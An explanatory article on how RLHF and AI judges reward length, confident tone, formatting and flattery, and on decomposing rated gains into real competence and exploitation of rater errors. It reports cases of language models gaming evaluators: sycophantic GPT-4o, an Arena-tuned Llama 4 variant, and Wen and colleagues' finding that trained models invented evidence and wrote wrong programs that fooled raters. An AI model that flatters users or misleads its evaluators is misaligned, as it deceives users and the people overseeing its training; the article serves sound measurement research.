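# Separating real improvement from exploitation of rater weaknesses in AI performance gains

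## How ratings are made and how a model can gain from their errors

Developers of AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, measure much of their progress by ratings. A person or a program compares answers from a new version of a model with those from an older one, and the version that wins more often gets the higher score. Developers also use similar judgments to train models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people would rate highly.

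A *rated gain* is a rise in score from one version of a model to the next. The new version may do its task better by some stated standard other than the rating, which is a gain in *competence*. It may also produce more of something that the *evaluator*, the person or program that gives the score, wrongly rewards, such as length or a confident tone. *Exploitation* is the part of a rated gain that comes from the evaluator's errors. The term does not imply intent.

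### One answer's way through training

Suppose a user writes that their bread dough did not rise, mentions that they dissolved the yeast in water just off the boil, and asks what went wrong. A good answer would say briefly that the water killed the yeast. Whether a model gives that answer depends partly on a training procedure that OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which started with GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but often failed to do what its user wanted.

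First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that models had produced for the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training raises the number for the preferred answer in each pair and lowers it for the other. In the last stage, which involved no people, the model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because the researchers expected problems if training pushed the reward too high.

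If the contractors preferred a list of nine possible causes to the one sentence about hot water, the reward model gives lists a higher score. The last stage then makes lists more common, including on questions whose answers nobody ranked.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Some of that preference surely reflected competence, because on tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The contractors judged this too, so it is not a fully separate check. Companies now run the training procedure as a loop, with fresh comparisons and new reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. AI models supply some of the comparisons.

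Comparisons are popular because judging answers is easier than writing them, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. But the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert notes in the course's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so one of two wrong answers still wins.

### Three scores for one answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores that people commonly lump together as "quality". *True task success* is what the developer wants, such as a correct diagnosis of the dough. Measuring it usually requires experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive for routine use. The *human rating* is what developers collect in practice, from individuals with limited time. The *proxy reward* is the cheap automatic score that the model is trained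 to increase, typically the output of a reward model.

A hurried rater makes mistakes that an unhurried expert would avoid, and a reward model that imitates hurried raters learns their mistakes and adds some of its own. Raters also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's training contractors made the same choice in about 73% of comparisons.

True task success is also somewhat idealised. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that any real stand-in for it, such as expert review or independently written tests, is also imperfect, and asks researchers to state what theirs measures. A *reference measure* is a stand-in that is independent of the rating and more trustworthy than it, though still fallible.

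### Who or what gives the rating

The largest public source of crowd votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over marks out of ten because so many different people could hardly apply one marking scheme. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each AI model a rating such that

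P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the ratings of A and B. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance for each side, and a lead of 0.32 means 58%. Reward models commonly rest on the same formula, with two answers in place of two AI models.

Expert raters are slower and more expensive. For *GDPval*, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work in their own field. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The blinding was also incomplete, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

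Much rating now involves no person. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers, often against a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes such lists as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks, but one that depends strongly on the judge. In mathematics and programming, developers can use answer keys and automatic tests. An appealing but wrong answer is less likely to pass these, but they check only what their author thought to include.

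### What raters wrongly reward

The dough question shows the main weaknesses, the first of which is a preference for length. Two answers both blame the hot water, but the rater prefers the one that also discusses flour, salt, altitude and the oven. In the data sets that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews, longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred ones, and RLHF then amplifies this initially slight skew. Lambert's explanation is that long answers seem thorough and trustworthy to the average reader.

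Formatting can also raise ratings. The same four sentences do better with a heading, bullet points and a bold "Key takeaway". This preference is hard to call an error outright, because headings can help a reader. The experts in GDPval counted structure and format as part of the quality of the work, which is reasonable for a slide deck. AI judges may favour formatting more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges favoured formatted answers much more strongly than human readers did, though the comparison rested on two readers and 30 pairs. A preference for headings is an error only if the standard of competence gives headings no credit, so evaluators have to set that standard before measuring anything.

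Confident wording is a clearer case. Suppose the user had said nothing about the water. One answer says with certainty that the yeast was dead, while another says that dead yeast and a cold kitchen are both possible and explains how to tell them apart. The rater prefers the first, although nothing in the question supports its certainty. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls this assertiveness bias and lists a related one, authority bias, in which citations raise an answer's score whether or not the answer is right.

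Raters can also reward flattery and agreement, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If the user suspects the salt, an answer that praises their instinct and agrees that the salt is to blame gets a higher rating than one that points to the water. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an earlier analysis of human comparisons found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's view. The risk is presumably greatest when the rater also wrote the question. Lambert lists whether one person should do both jobs as an open problem.

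The last weakness is that raters miss errors that take too much time or effort to check. Suppose an answer tells the user to replace dried yeast with a third as much fresh yeast, when the amount should go up. The rater would catch the mistake only by looking it up, and doesn't. Even raters with a reason to be careful may not have enough time. Wen and colleagues paid their raters more for correct verdicts, but allowed three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ten minutes for a computer program. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Such tests would miss a program that fails only on large or unusual inputs.

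### Why optimisation settles on the errors

A model can gain from these errors without intending to deceive. Suppose that 4% of its answers contain a flattering remark, and that the evaluator scores those answers above all others. If 16 answers are drawn and only the highest-scoring one is kept, a procedure called *best-of-n*, the chance that the kept answer contains flattery is 1 − 0.96^16, or about 48%, even though the model itself has not changed. Wahi makes the general point that an optimiser can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it, just by keeping what scores well.

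Training shifts the model's own habits in the same direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. Under light training pressure, and for a trait that an answer either has or lacks,

change in frequency ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it),

where p is how often the trait appeared before training and β is the strength of the pressure. The trait spreads if answers that have it earn more on average, for whatever reason. If the model almost never flatters on some question, p(1 − p) is close to zero and light training has little to amplify. Under heavy pressure the averages stop being a safe guide, because a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones.

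The formula applies equally to good traits. If correct answers score higher than wrong ones, correctness spreads too, which is why RLHF improves models and why most rated gains are probably a mix of real improvement and exploited rater errors. Wahi observes that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the order of the answers stays the same. Errors cause harm when they vary with something the model can change.

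Revising a prompt can exploit a rater's errors just as training can. In a case that Wahi reports, an automatic procedure rewrote a system's instructions to get better ratings from an AI judge. The judge then passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, because the system had adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

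Developers can add another round of selection when they choose what to submit. Arena lets them try several unreleased variants of a model, under rules set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that Meta's Llama 4 reached second place in April 2025 with a variant that was tuned for Arena's voters and gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released version later ranked far down the table.

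### Why fresh questions are not enough

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In its popular version, the law holds that a measure stops being reliable when people start aiming for it. In machine learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term *overoptimisation* for optimising a proxy so far that performance on the true objective eventually gets worse.

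Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, which is easy to confuse with it. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so its score drops on questions it has not seen. An overoptimised model has learned how to score highly with a particular evaluator, and its high score carries over to new questions. The usual remedy of testing on new questions can therefore miss the problem, because the fault is in the measure.

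Testing with new raters also cannot rule out errors that they share with the original raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors who had supplied none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. This is good evidence against overfitting to particular people. But the second group came from the same vendors, and if both groups favor long answers, their agreement will not expose that bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises a related worry that shared working conditions may bias tired or strained raters in the same direction, which a check of their agreement would not reveal.

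This happened in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to Lambert, the update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It did well in offline tests, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. Some expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. After its release, the model endorsed almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

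Suppose a developer's new version wins 58% of 1,000 independent comparisons against the old one. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the raters' preference. The new version might correct the old one's mistakes on 16% of questions, win all of those and split the rest evenly, which gives 16 plus half of 84, or 58. Or it might be no more accurate than before, but on 16% of questions add a confident paragraph that nobody checks, and win those instead. Any mixture of the two that adds up to 16% of questions would also produce a 58% win rate. Working out how much better the new version is therefore requires evidence from outside the ratings.

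## Writing the split as an equation

Suppose a developer has such evidence, in the form of a second score that measures how well each version really does its task. The simplest way to split the rated gain is to subtract one score from the other. Wahi defines the *proxy gap* of a model as

g = proxy score − true score,

where both scores are averages over the same kinds of question. A positive gap means that the evaluator overrates the model. Since it may have overrated the old version too, the more useful quantity is the change:

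g(new) − g(old) = rated gain − true gain.

This is the part of the rated gain that no gain in the task matches.

Wahi's paper illustrates the subtraction with a small numerical model. The system can give only five answers, each with a known true score and a known proxy score between 0 and 1, and a stand-in for prompt revision shifts it towards answers with high proxy scores. One evaluator overrates two rare, poor answers. Its score for the system rises from 0.30 to 0.79 while the true score rises from 0.31 to 0.60, so the gap widens by 0.20 and most of the gain is real. Another evaluator overrates a common, worthless answer. Its score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true score falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The gap widens by 0.39, about three times the rated gain, because the evaluator's errors offset the 0.27 fall in the true score and also produced the 0.12 rise in the rating.

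The subtraction works only if both scores use the same scale. Taking the change in the gap removes a constant offset between the scores, but not a difference in units. One cannot, for example, subtract a five-point rise in accuracy from a lead of 0.32 in a Bradley-Terry rating. Even two percentages may not be comparable, because they can count different things. For the system that adopted its judge's vocabulary, the 56.9-point rise in the pass rate is not a proxy gap, because the pass rate counted explanations and the precision counted reported defects. Wahi advises reporting both scores separately, whatever else one computes from them.

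If the evaluator's error on any single answer lies within a range of width M, the gap can widen by at most M × √(d/2), where d is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new version's answers have moved from the old one's. This limit can be calculated without true scores, but it is very high. With approve-or-reject ratings, the error runs from −1 (a rejected correct answer) to +1 (an approved wrong one), so M is 2. Just drawing two answers and keeping the better-rated one can produce a d of up to 0.19, which puts the limit at 62 percentage points.

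### The equation for approve-or-reject ratings

Ratings and correctness do share a scale when the evaluator approves or rejects each answer and a reference measure sorts the same answers into correct and wrong. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the evaluator approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves, which is the false positive rate. The overall approval rate is

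A = c·t + (1 − c)·f.

Statisticians have long used this relationship to correct the results of imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that approves everything. Such a judge has t = f = 1, so every model scores 100%, however many of its answers are wrong. The difference t − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well an evaluator distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that cannot tell them apart.

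To compare two versions, write Δ for new minus old and a bar for the average of old and new. The change in a product splits exactly into two parts:

c₁t₁ − c₀t₀ = Δc·t̄ + c̄·Δt.

The same rule applied to the wrong answers gives −Δc·f̄ + (1 − c̄)·Δf. Adding the two lines gives

ΔA = Δc·(t̄ − f̄) + c̄·Δt + (1 − c̄)·Δf.

The three terms add up exactly to the total change in approval. The *competence term*, Δc·(t̄ − f̄), is the rise in approval from having more correct answers. The *correct-approval term*, c̄·Δt, is the rise from the evaluator accepting correct answers more often, and the *false-approval term*, (1 − c̄)·Δf, is the rise from the evaluator accepting wrong answers more often.

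Here is a constructed example, which ignores sampling error.

| | Old version | New version | Change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct (c) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Approval of correct answers (t) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.825 |
| Approval of wrong answers (f) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| Overall approval (A) | 0.600 | 0.715 | 0.115 | |

Approval rises by 11.5 percentage points. The competence term is 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75 points. The correct-approval term is 0.525 × 0.05, or about 2.6 points, and the false-approval term is 0.475 × 0.15, or about 7.1 points. Well over half of the rated gain comes from raters approving wrong answers more often.

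The proxy gap gives a different figure for the same data. It widened by 6.5 points, from 10 for the old version (60 − 50) to 16.5 for the new one (71.5 − 55), which leaves 5 points of real gain, not 1.75. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Δc, which is 5 points, is how much better the model has become, while the competence term is how much of the rise in ratings that improvement accounts for. The competence term is smaller because each of the five additional correct answers per hundred questions would have had a 47.5% chance of approval even if it were wrong. Being right raises that chance to 82.5%, so each adds only about a third of an approval. If a report gives only one of the two figures, readers may mistake it for the other.

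### What happens if the approval rates are out of date

Measuring t and f takes reference labels, which are expensive, so it is tempting to measure them once and reuse them. The approval equation can be solved for accuracy:

c = (A − f) / (t − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, for AI judges' raw scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing the judge's error rates from one model for another requires assuming that the judge errs equally often on both.

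Exploitation breaks that assumption. In the constructed example, an analyst who measured t = 0.80 and f = 0.40 on the old version, and then saw an approval rate of 0.715 for the new one, would compute (0.715 − 0.40) / 0.40 and get an accuracy of 79%, when the true figure is 55%. The correction counts the raters' new mistakes as 24 extra points of accuracy, which is worse than no correction. The rates have to come from fresh labels on each version's own answers. Even then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, the estimate becomes unstable if t − f is small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors in either rate.

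### The same split in demography and economics

The three-term equation is a small case of a method from the 1950s. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, wanted to explain why two populations have different death rates. One population may be older, or its people may die more often at every age. Her 1955 paper split the difference into a part for composition and a part for rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formulas:

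composition part = sum over groups of (average rate × difference in the group's share)

rate part = sum over groups of (average share × difference in the group's rate)

If the groups are correct and wrong answers instead of age bands, and the rate is the approval rate instead of the death rate, the composition part is the competence term. The rate part is the sum of the correct-approval and false-approval terms.

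In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a version based on regression. Oaxaca used it to estimate how much of the wage gap between men and women came from differences in their characteristics, and how much from employers paying differently for the same characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this method and Kitagawa's give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Approval of correct and wrong answers meets these conditions. Kitagawa's form also needs no individual ratings, so an outsider can calculate the split from the values of c, t and f that a developer publishes for each version. The regression form is the right one for marks out of ten or the scores of a reward model.

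Researchers in both fields have also learned to interpret the rate part carefully. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which uses the method to compare groups in the UK, notes that this part also includes the effects of factors the researchers did not observe, and that the method makes no causal assumptions. With ratings, the most important unobserved factor is probably how obvious the errors are.

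Suppose the old version gives 50 wrong answers in every hundred. Ten are glaring errors, which raters approve 10% of the time, and 40 are subtle ones, which they approve 47.5% of the time, so the false positive rate is 40%. The new version fixes the ten glaring errors and changes nothing else. The remaining errors are all subtle, so the false positive rate rises to 47.5%. Yet no wrong answer has become more convincing, and raters approve 19 wrong answers instead of 20. If they approve 80% of correct answers in both versions, overall approval rises from 60% to 67%. The equation assigns 3.4 of those 7 points to the false-approval term, even though all 7 came from fixing errors.

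Kitagawa's formulas allow any number of groups, so an analyst can fix the problem by treating glaring and subtle errors as separate groups. No approval rate then changes, and the whole gain moves to the composition part. An analyst who finds a large false-approval term should therefore check whether both versions make the same kind of errors before calling it exploitation.

### Why raters accept more correct answers

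The correct-approval term is the hardest to classify. Suppose the old version correctly told the baker that the water killed the yeast, but the rater rejected the answer because they had never heard of this. The new version adds that yeast is a living organism and dies at high temperatures, and the rater approves. This is a real improvement, because the user can now see why the answer is right. But if the new version had instead added "as any professional baker will confirm", it would also have won approval, and the phrase would have worked just as well for a wrong answer.

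Experiments on how people use AI advice suggest that real improvement is difficult to separate from exploitation of rater weaknesses. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Although only the first change was statistically significant, the paper rightly warns against concluding that explanations help people recognise good advice, because the effect on correct advice did not differ reliably from the effect on wrong advice.

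*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is less encouraging. People who saw only an AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Explanations written by a language model made people follow predictions more often overall, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and decisions did not become meaningfully more accurate. The people in both experiments were making decisions rather than rating answers, but the choice to accept or reject is much the same.

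Some additions do help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on an AI's answers, whereas sources helped users reject wrong ones. As a rough test, if a change in presentation raises t without raising f, raters are getting better at recognising correct answers, and the correct-approval term looks like a benefit. If it raises both, general persuasiveness is the more likely explanation.

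In the constructed example, t rises by 5 points and f by 15, so t − f falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Although t had less room to rise, wrong answers also gained more when measured by the odds of approval, which went up by a factor of 1.8 for wrong answers and 1.4 for correct ones. Persuasion probably accounts for much of the correct-approval term here, but not necessarily all of it, since the new version could both explain its correct answers better and make its wrong ones look more convincing. Without further evidence, exploitation should be reported as a range, from 7.1 to 9.75 of the 11.5 points, depending on how one classifies the 2.6 points from the correct-approval term.

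### The choice of weights

The equation weights each change by the average of the old and new values, but other weights are possible. One alternative is to change accuracy and the approval rates one at a time. If accuracy changes first, the weight on the extra correct answers is the old value of t − f, 0.40. If the approval rates change first, the weight is the new value, 0.30. Kitagawa also offered the option of using the old values throughout and reporting the remainder as a separate interaction.

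| Points of approval | Accuracy changes first | Approval rates change first | Average weights | Old weights plus interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Correct answers approved more | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.625 | 2.50 |
| Wrong answers approved more | 6.75 | 7.50 | 7.125 | 7.50 |
| Interaction | – | – | – | −0.50 |
| Total | 11.50 | 11.50 | 11.50 | 11.50 |

All four columns describe the same data and differ only in where they put the half point that belongs to the changes jointly. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that the usual schemes assign the whole joint effect to one factor or the other, so their results agree when that effect is zero and can differ widely when it isn't.

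The joint effect is small here, but it can change the sign of a result. For example, a new version's accuracy might rise from 40% to 60%, while approval of correct answers falls from 70% to 60% and approval of wrong answers rises from 40% to 70%. This could happen if the new version's wrong answers are flattering and its correct ones are unwelcome. Overall approval rises by 12 points. The accuracy gain contributes 6 points at the old approval rates but minus 2 at the new ones, because raters now approve of wrong answers more often than correct ones.

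Such reversals occur in real data too. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one set of hospital records. With ordinary linear regression, 27 subsets had at least one component whose sign depended on which sex was the reference. With the most flexible model tested, 76 did, though only 19 of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. In one subset, differences in the patients' condition on admission appeared to raise men's mortality by 2.1 percentage points with women as the reference and to lower it by 0.7 points with men as the reference, though the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. More data would not remove the problem, because reversals can occur even when the researcher knows every quantity exactly.

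Averaging over all possible orders gives a single answer, the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should share what they earn together. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this method combines. The contributions add up to the total, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome gets zero, and contributions combine linearly when outcomes do. In their worked example, part of the outcome depends on the product of two factors, and each factor receives half of that part. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, shows that for a split into composition and rates, averaging over both orders is the same as using midpoint weights. This also holds with c,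 t and f as three separate factors, because t and f never multiply each other, so the average weights in the three-term equation already give the Shapley values.

Dividing the joint effect equally is only a convention. It follows from the demand that all factors be treated alike, and nothing in the ratings shows that half of the effect belongs to competence. Quintero and colleagues also object that the average can hide something important. In the flattering example, it gives competence a contribution of plus 2 points, which looks like a small benefit and conceals that raters have begun to prefer wrong answers. They advise reporting the results for both reference groups. For ratings, that means publishing the first two columns of the table next to the average, which takes no extra data. The choice of reference group hardly matters if the two results differ by half a point, but if they differ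 in sign, the average is not worth quoting by itself.

### Whether style is part of competence

To use the equation, someone must first decide which answers are correct. This is easy with an answer key, but for many chatbot requests it involves deciding whether clarity, warmth and formatting count.

*Style and information*, a chapter in Lambert's textbook published by Manning, argues that improvements in presentation should count as real. Early critics dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". Lambert replies that people constantly get value from style and that it is closely tied to the information itself, which is why a well-told version of familiar material can become a bestseller. The chapter attributes the very high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to a more fun personality, and holds that if RLHF only made models more fun, that would still be "delivered value". A user who gets a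 correct diagnosis in an unreadable paragraph has indeed received a worse answer than one who gets it written clearly. On Lambert's view, an analyst who counts every effect of presentation as exploitation is measuring something narrower than what users want.

However, what people enjoy can differ from what helps them. *Is That Clear?* cites studies in which measures that made people think harder reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but the same people rated those measures less favourably. The measures would therefore score lower under a standard that gave credit for a pleasant experience. The explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* made people more willing to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. A friendly answer also doesn't help a user whose bread fails again because the answer was wrong.

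Lambert is surely right that presentation can be part of the task, and for a bedtime story it is a large part. But if good style means whatever raters approve of, then every approved answer is competent by definition, so t is 1, f is 0, and the equation shows no exploitation for any model. Clarity can count as competence if it is measured by something other than approval, such as whether readers can say afterwards what went wrong with the dough and what to do next time. So can warmth, though a good independent measure of it is harder to think of. Style-adjusted rankings instead try to remove presentation from the score.

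The choice of standard for competence can matter far more than the choice of weights. In the example where approval rose by 11.5 points, suppose a separate test of readers shows which correct answers are clear. Answers that are both correct and clear rise from 30% of all answers in the old version to 44% in the new one, while those that are correct but unclear fall from 20% to 11%. In both versions, raters approve 90% of the clear correct answers and 65% of the unclear correct ones, which reproduces the original values of t exactly. If competence means being correct, the competence term is still 1.75 points, or 15% of the rise in approval. If it means being both correct and clear, the term is 5.3 points, or 46% of the rise.

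Either standard is defensible, so the analyst has to choose before seeing the ratings. Anyone who has already seen the results will find good reasons for the standard they prefer, whether they are a developer who wants to count clarity and report the 15% or a critic who wants to exclude it and report the 46%. Quintero and colleagues similarly note that a researcher with an agenda could pick the more convenient reference group, and they add that the choice of sample, variables and model offers plenty of other opportunities. A written plan would state what makes an answer correct, whether presentation earns credit and how to measure it, and which weights the split will use. Where people disagree about the standard, as they often will about style, the plan can name two standards and commit the analyst to publishing both results.

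## Scoring the same answers against an independent measure

Once an analyst has set the standard of competence, they can apply it most directly by using a reference measure to rescore answers that raters have already judged. Suppose raters approved 60 of the old version's 100 answers and 70 of the new version's 100, but 50 from each version were correct by the reference measure. The new version gave no more correct answers than the old one, so the ten extra approvals need another explanation. Comparing the rater's judgment with the reference score for each answer shows how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

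Both versions should answer the same questions. This reduces the margin of error, because accuracy then changes only through questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share q of n questions, and the overall change is small, the margin on the change in accuracy is about 1.96 × √(q/n). With 250 questions and q = 20%, that is 5.5 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 850 questions. If accuracy can be checked automatically, an analyst can measure it on thousands of answers and pay for human ratings on a random sample.

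### Choosing the measure and keeping it out of training

A useful reference measure fails for different reasons than the rater does. For example, a confident tone doesn't affect whether an answer matches an answer key or passes a set of software tests. For the question about bread dough, an experienced baker with no time limit would be a reasonable reference. It would be better to have several people follow the advice and see whether their bread rises, which is slow but keeps appealing wording from affecting the result.

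Automatic measures can be inaccurate. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that reviewed contracts and had to quote any passage that broke the rules. A program accepted a quotation if its words overlapped enough with the passage a human reviewer had marked. It failed correct quotations that skipped standard wording or shortened a long clause with an ellipsis, so it was partly measuring quoting style. An expert who read a few dozen passes and failures would catch a problem like this early.

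The measure also stops being independent once anyone uses it to improve the model, even if only to pick the best of several versions. In another project, Wahi adjusted an AI judge's instructions until its code-quality marks exactly matched the reference marks on 80% of a 15-item tuning set. On the full set of 54 items, the same judge matched on 51.9%.

That work split the test cases once, at the start, and showed the optimising program only one part. The other part yielded only one number, the overall pass rate. On the largest set, pass rates rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser could see and by 10.5 on the 19 it couldn't, which is decent evidence of a general improvement. Most of the other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the result by 12 points or more. Even a single number leaks information if developers keep using it to choose versions, so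 Wahi suggests keeping a final set that nobody has touched.

### An experiment with reading questions and computer programs

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) made this comparison in detail. They trained small open models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after the training, on two tasks with a trustworthy reference.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answers. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. People with no time limit had written the tests, an average of 34 per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

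The researchers used two rewards for QuALITY. The *general* reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Arena, and the *task-specific* reward came from one that imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages. APPS had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Since raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation among human verdicts (0.63).

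For the final ratings, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters did not know which version had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice. Raters stated their confidence that the answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

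Each task had 250 questions. The two versions were both right or both wrong on 200 of them, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers then reweighted the results to match how often each situation really occurred.

With the general reward on QuALITY, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. The raters' error rate, meaning the share of answers that they judged wrongly in either direction, rose by 7.4 points, from 40.8% to 48.2%. These three changes are enough to work out which answers gained approval. Let r be the share of all answers that raters rightly approve, w the share that they wrongly approve, and m the share that are correct but rejected. Then

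approval = r + w

correctness = r + m

rater error = w + m.

Adding approval to rater error and subtracting correctness leaves 2w, so

Δw = (Δapproval + Δerror − Δcorrectness) / 2 = (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3.

If all three figures describe the same answers with the same weights, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by 9.3 points, while the share that were right and approved rose by 0.1, so nearly all of the rated gain came from wrong answers.

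In the other two set-ups, Wen and colleagues found hardly any change in correctness, and the table treats the change as zero. Each point of real gain would move half a point from the "wrongly approved" column to the "rightly approved" one.

| Change in percentage points | Approval | Rater error | Correctness | Wrongly approved | Rightly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | −1.8 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
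| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | about 0 | about +11 | about −5 |
| APPS | +14.3 | +14.4 | about 0 | about +14 | about 0 |

The task-specific reward had the worst effect. After training with it, raters misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. Approval rose only modestly in this case because raters also approved fewer correct answers.

With 250 questions, the 1.8-point fall in correctness could easily be chance. The increase in rater error was statistically significant in all three set-ups, though only just for programming (p = 0.049), and it affected between 71% and 90% of individual raters, depending on the set-up. Carelessness does not explain the increase, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the old model's.

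### What the false positive rates measure

The paper's best-known figures are its false positive rates, the shares of wrong answers that raters approved. On QuALITY, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific one. On APPS, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the rates differ from f in the three-term equation, which covers all wrong answers.

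The model trained with the general reward was right about half the time both before and after training. If the reported rates applied to all of its wrong answers, the share of wrongly approved answers would have risen by 12 or 13 points, but it rose by only 9.3. The approval rate must therefore have risen less for the wrong answers those rates don't cover.

On QuALITY, the restriction rules out a shift from glaring to subtle errors as the cause of the rise. Each question had only one wrong option, so when both versions were wrong, they had picked the same option and only their arguments differed. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the programs, because two wrong programs for one problem can be wrong in different ways, and the newer one may be closer to correct.

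The arguments had become more persuasive. Both versions invented evidence, but the old model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model kept to one side and could produce plausible statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the old model's typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the old model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's convinced its rater.

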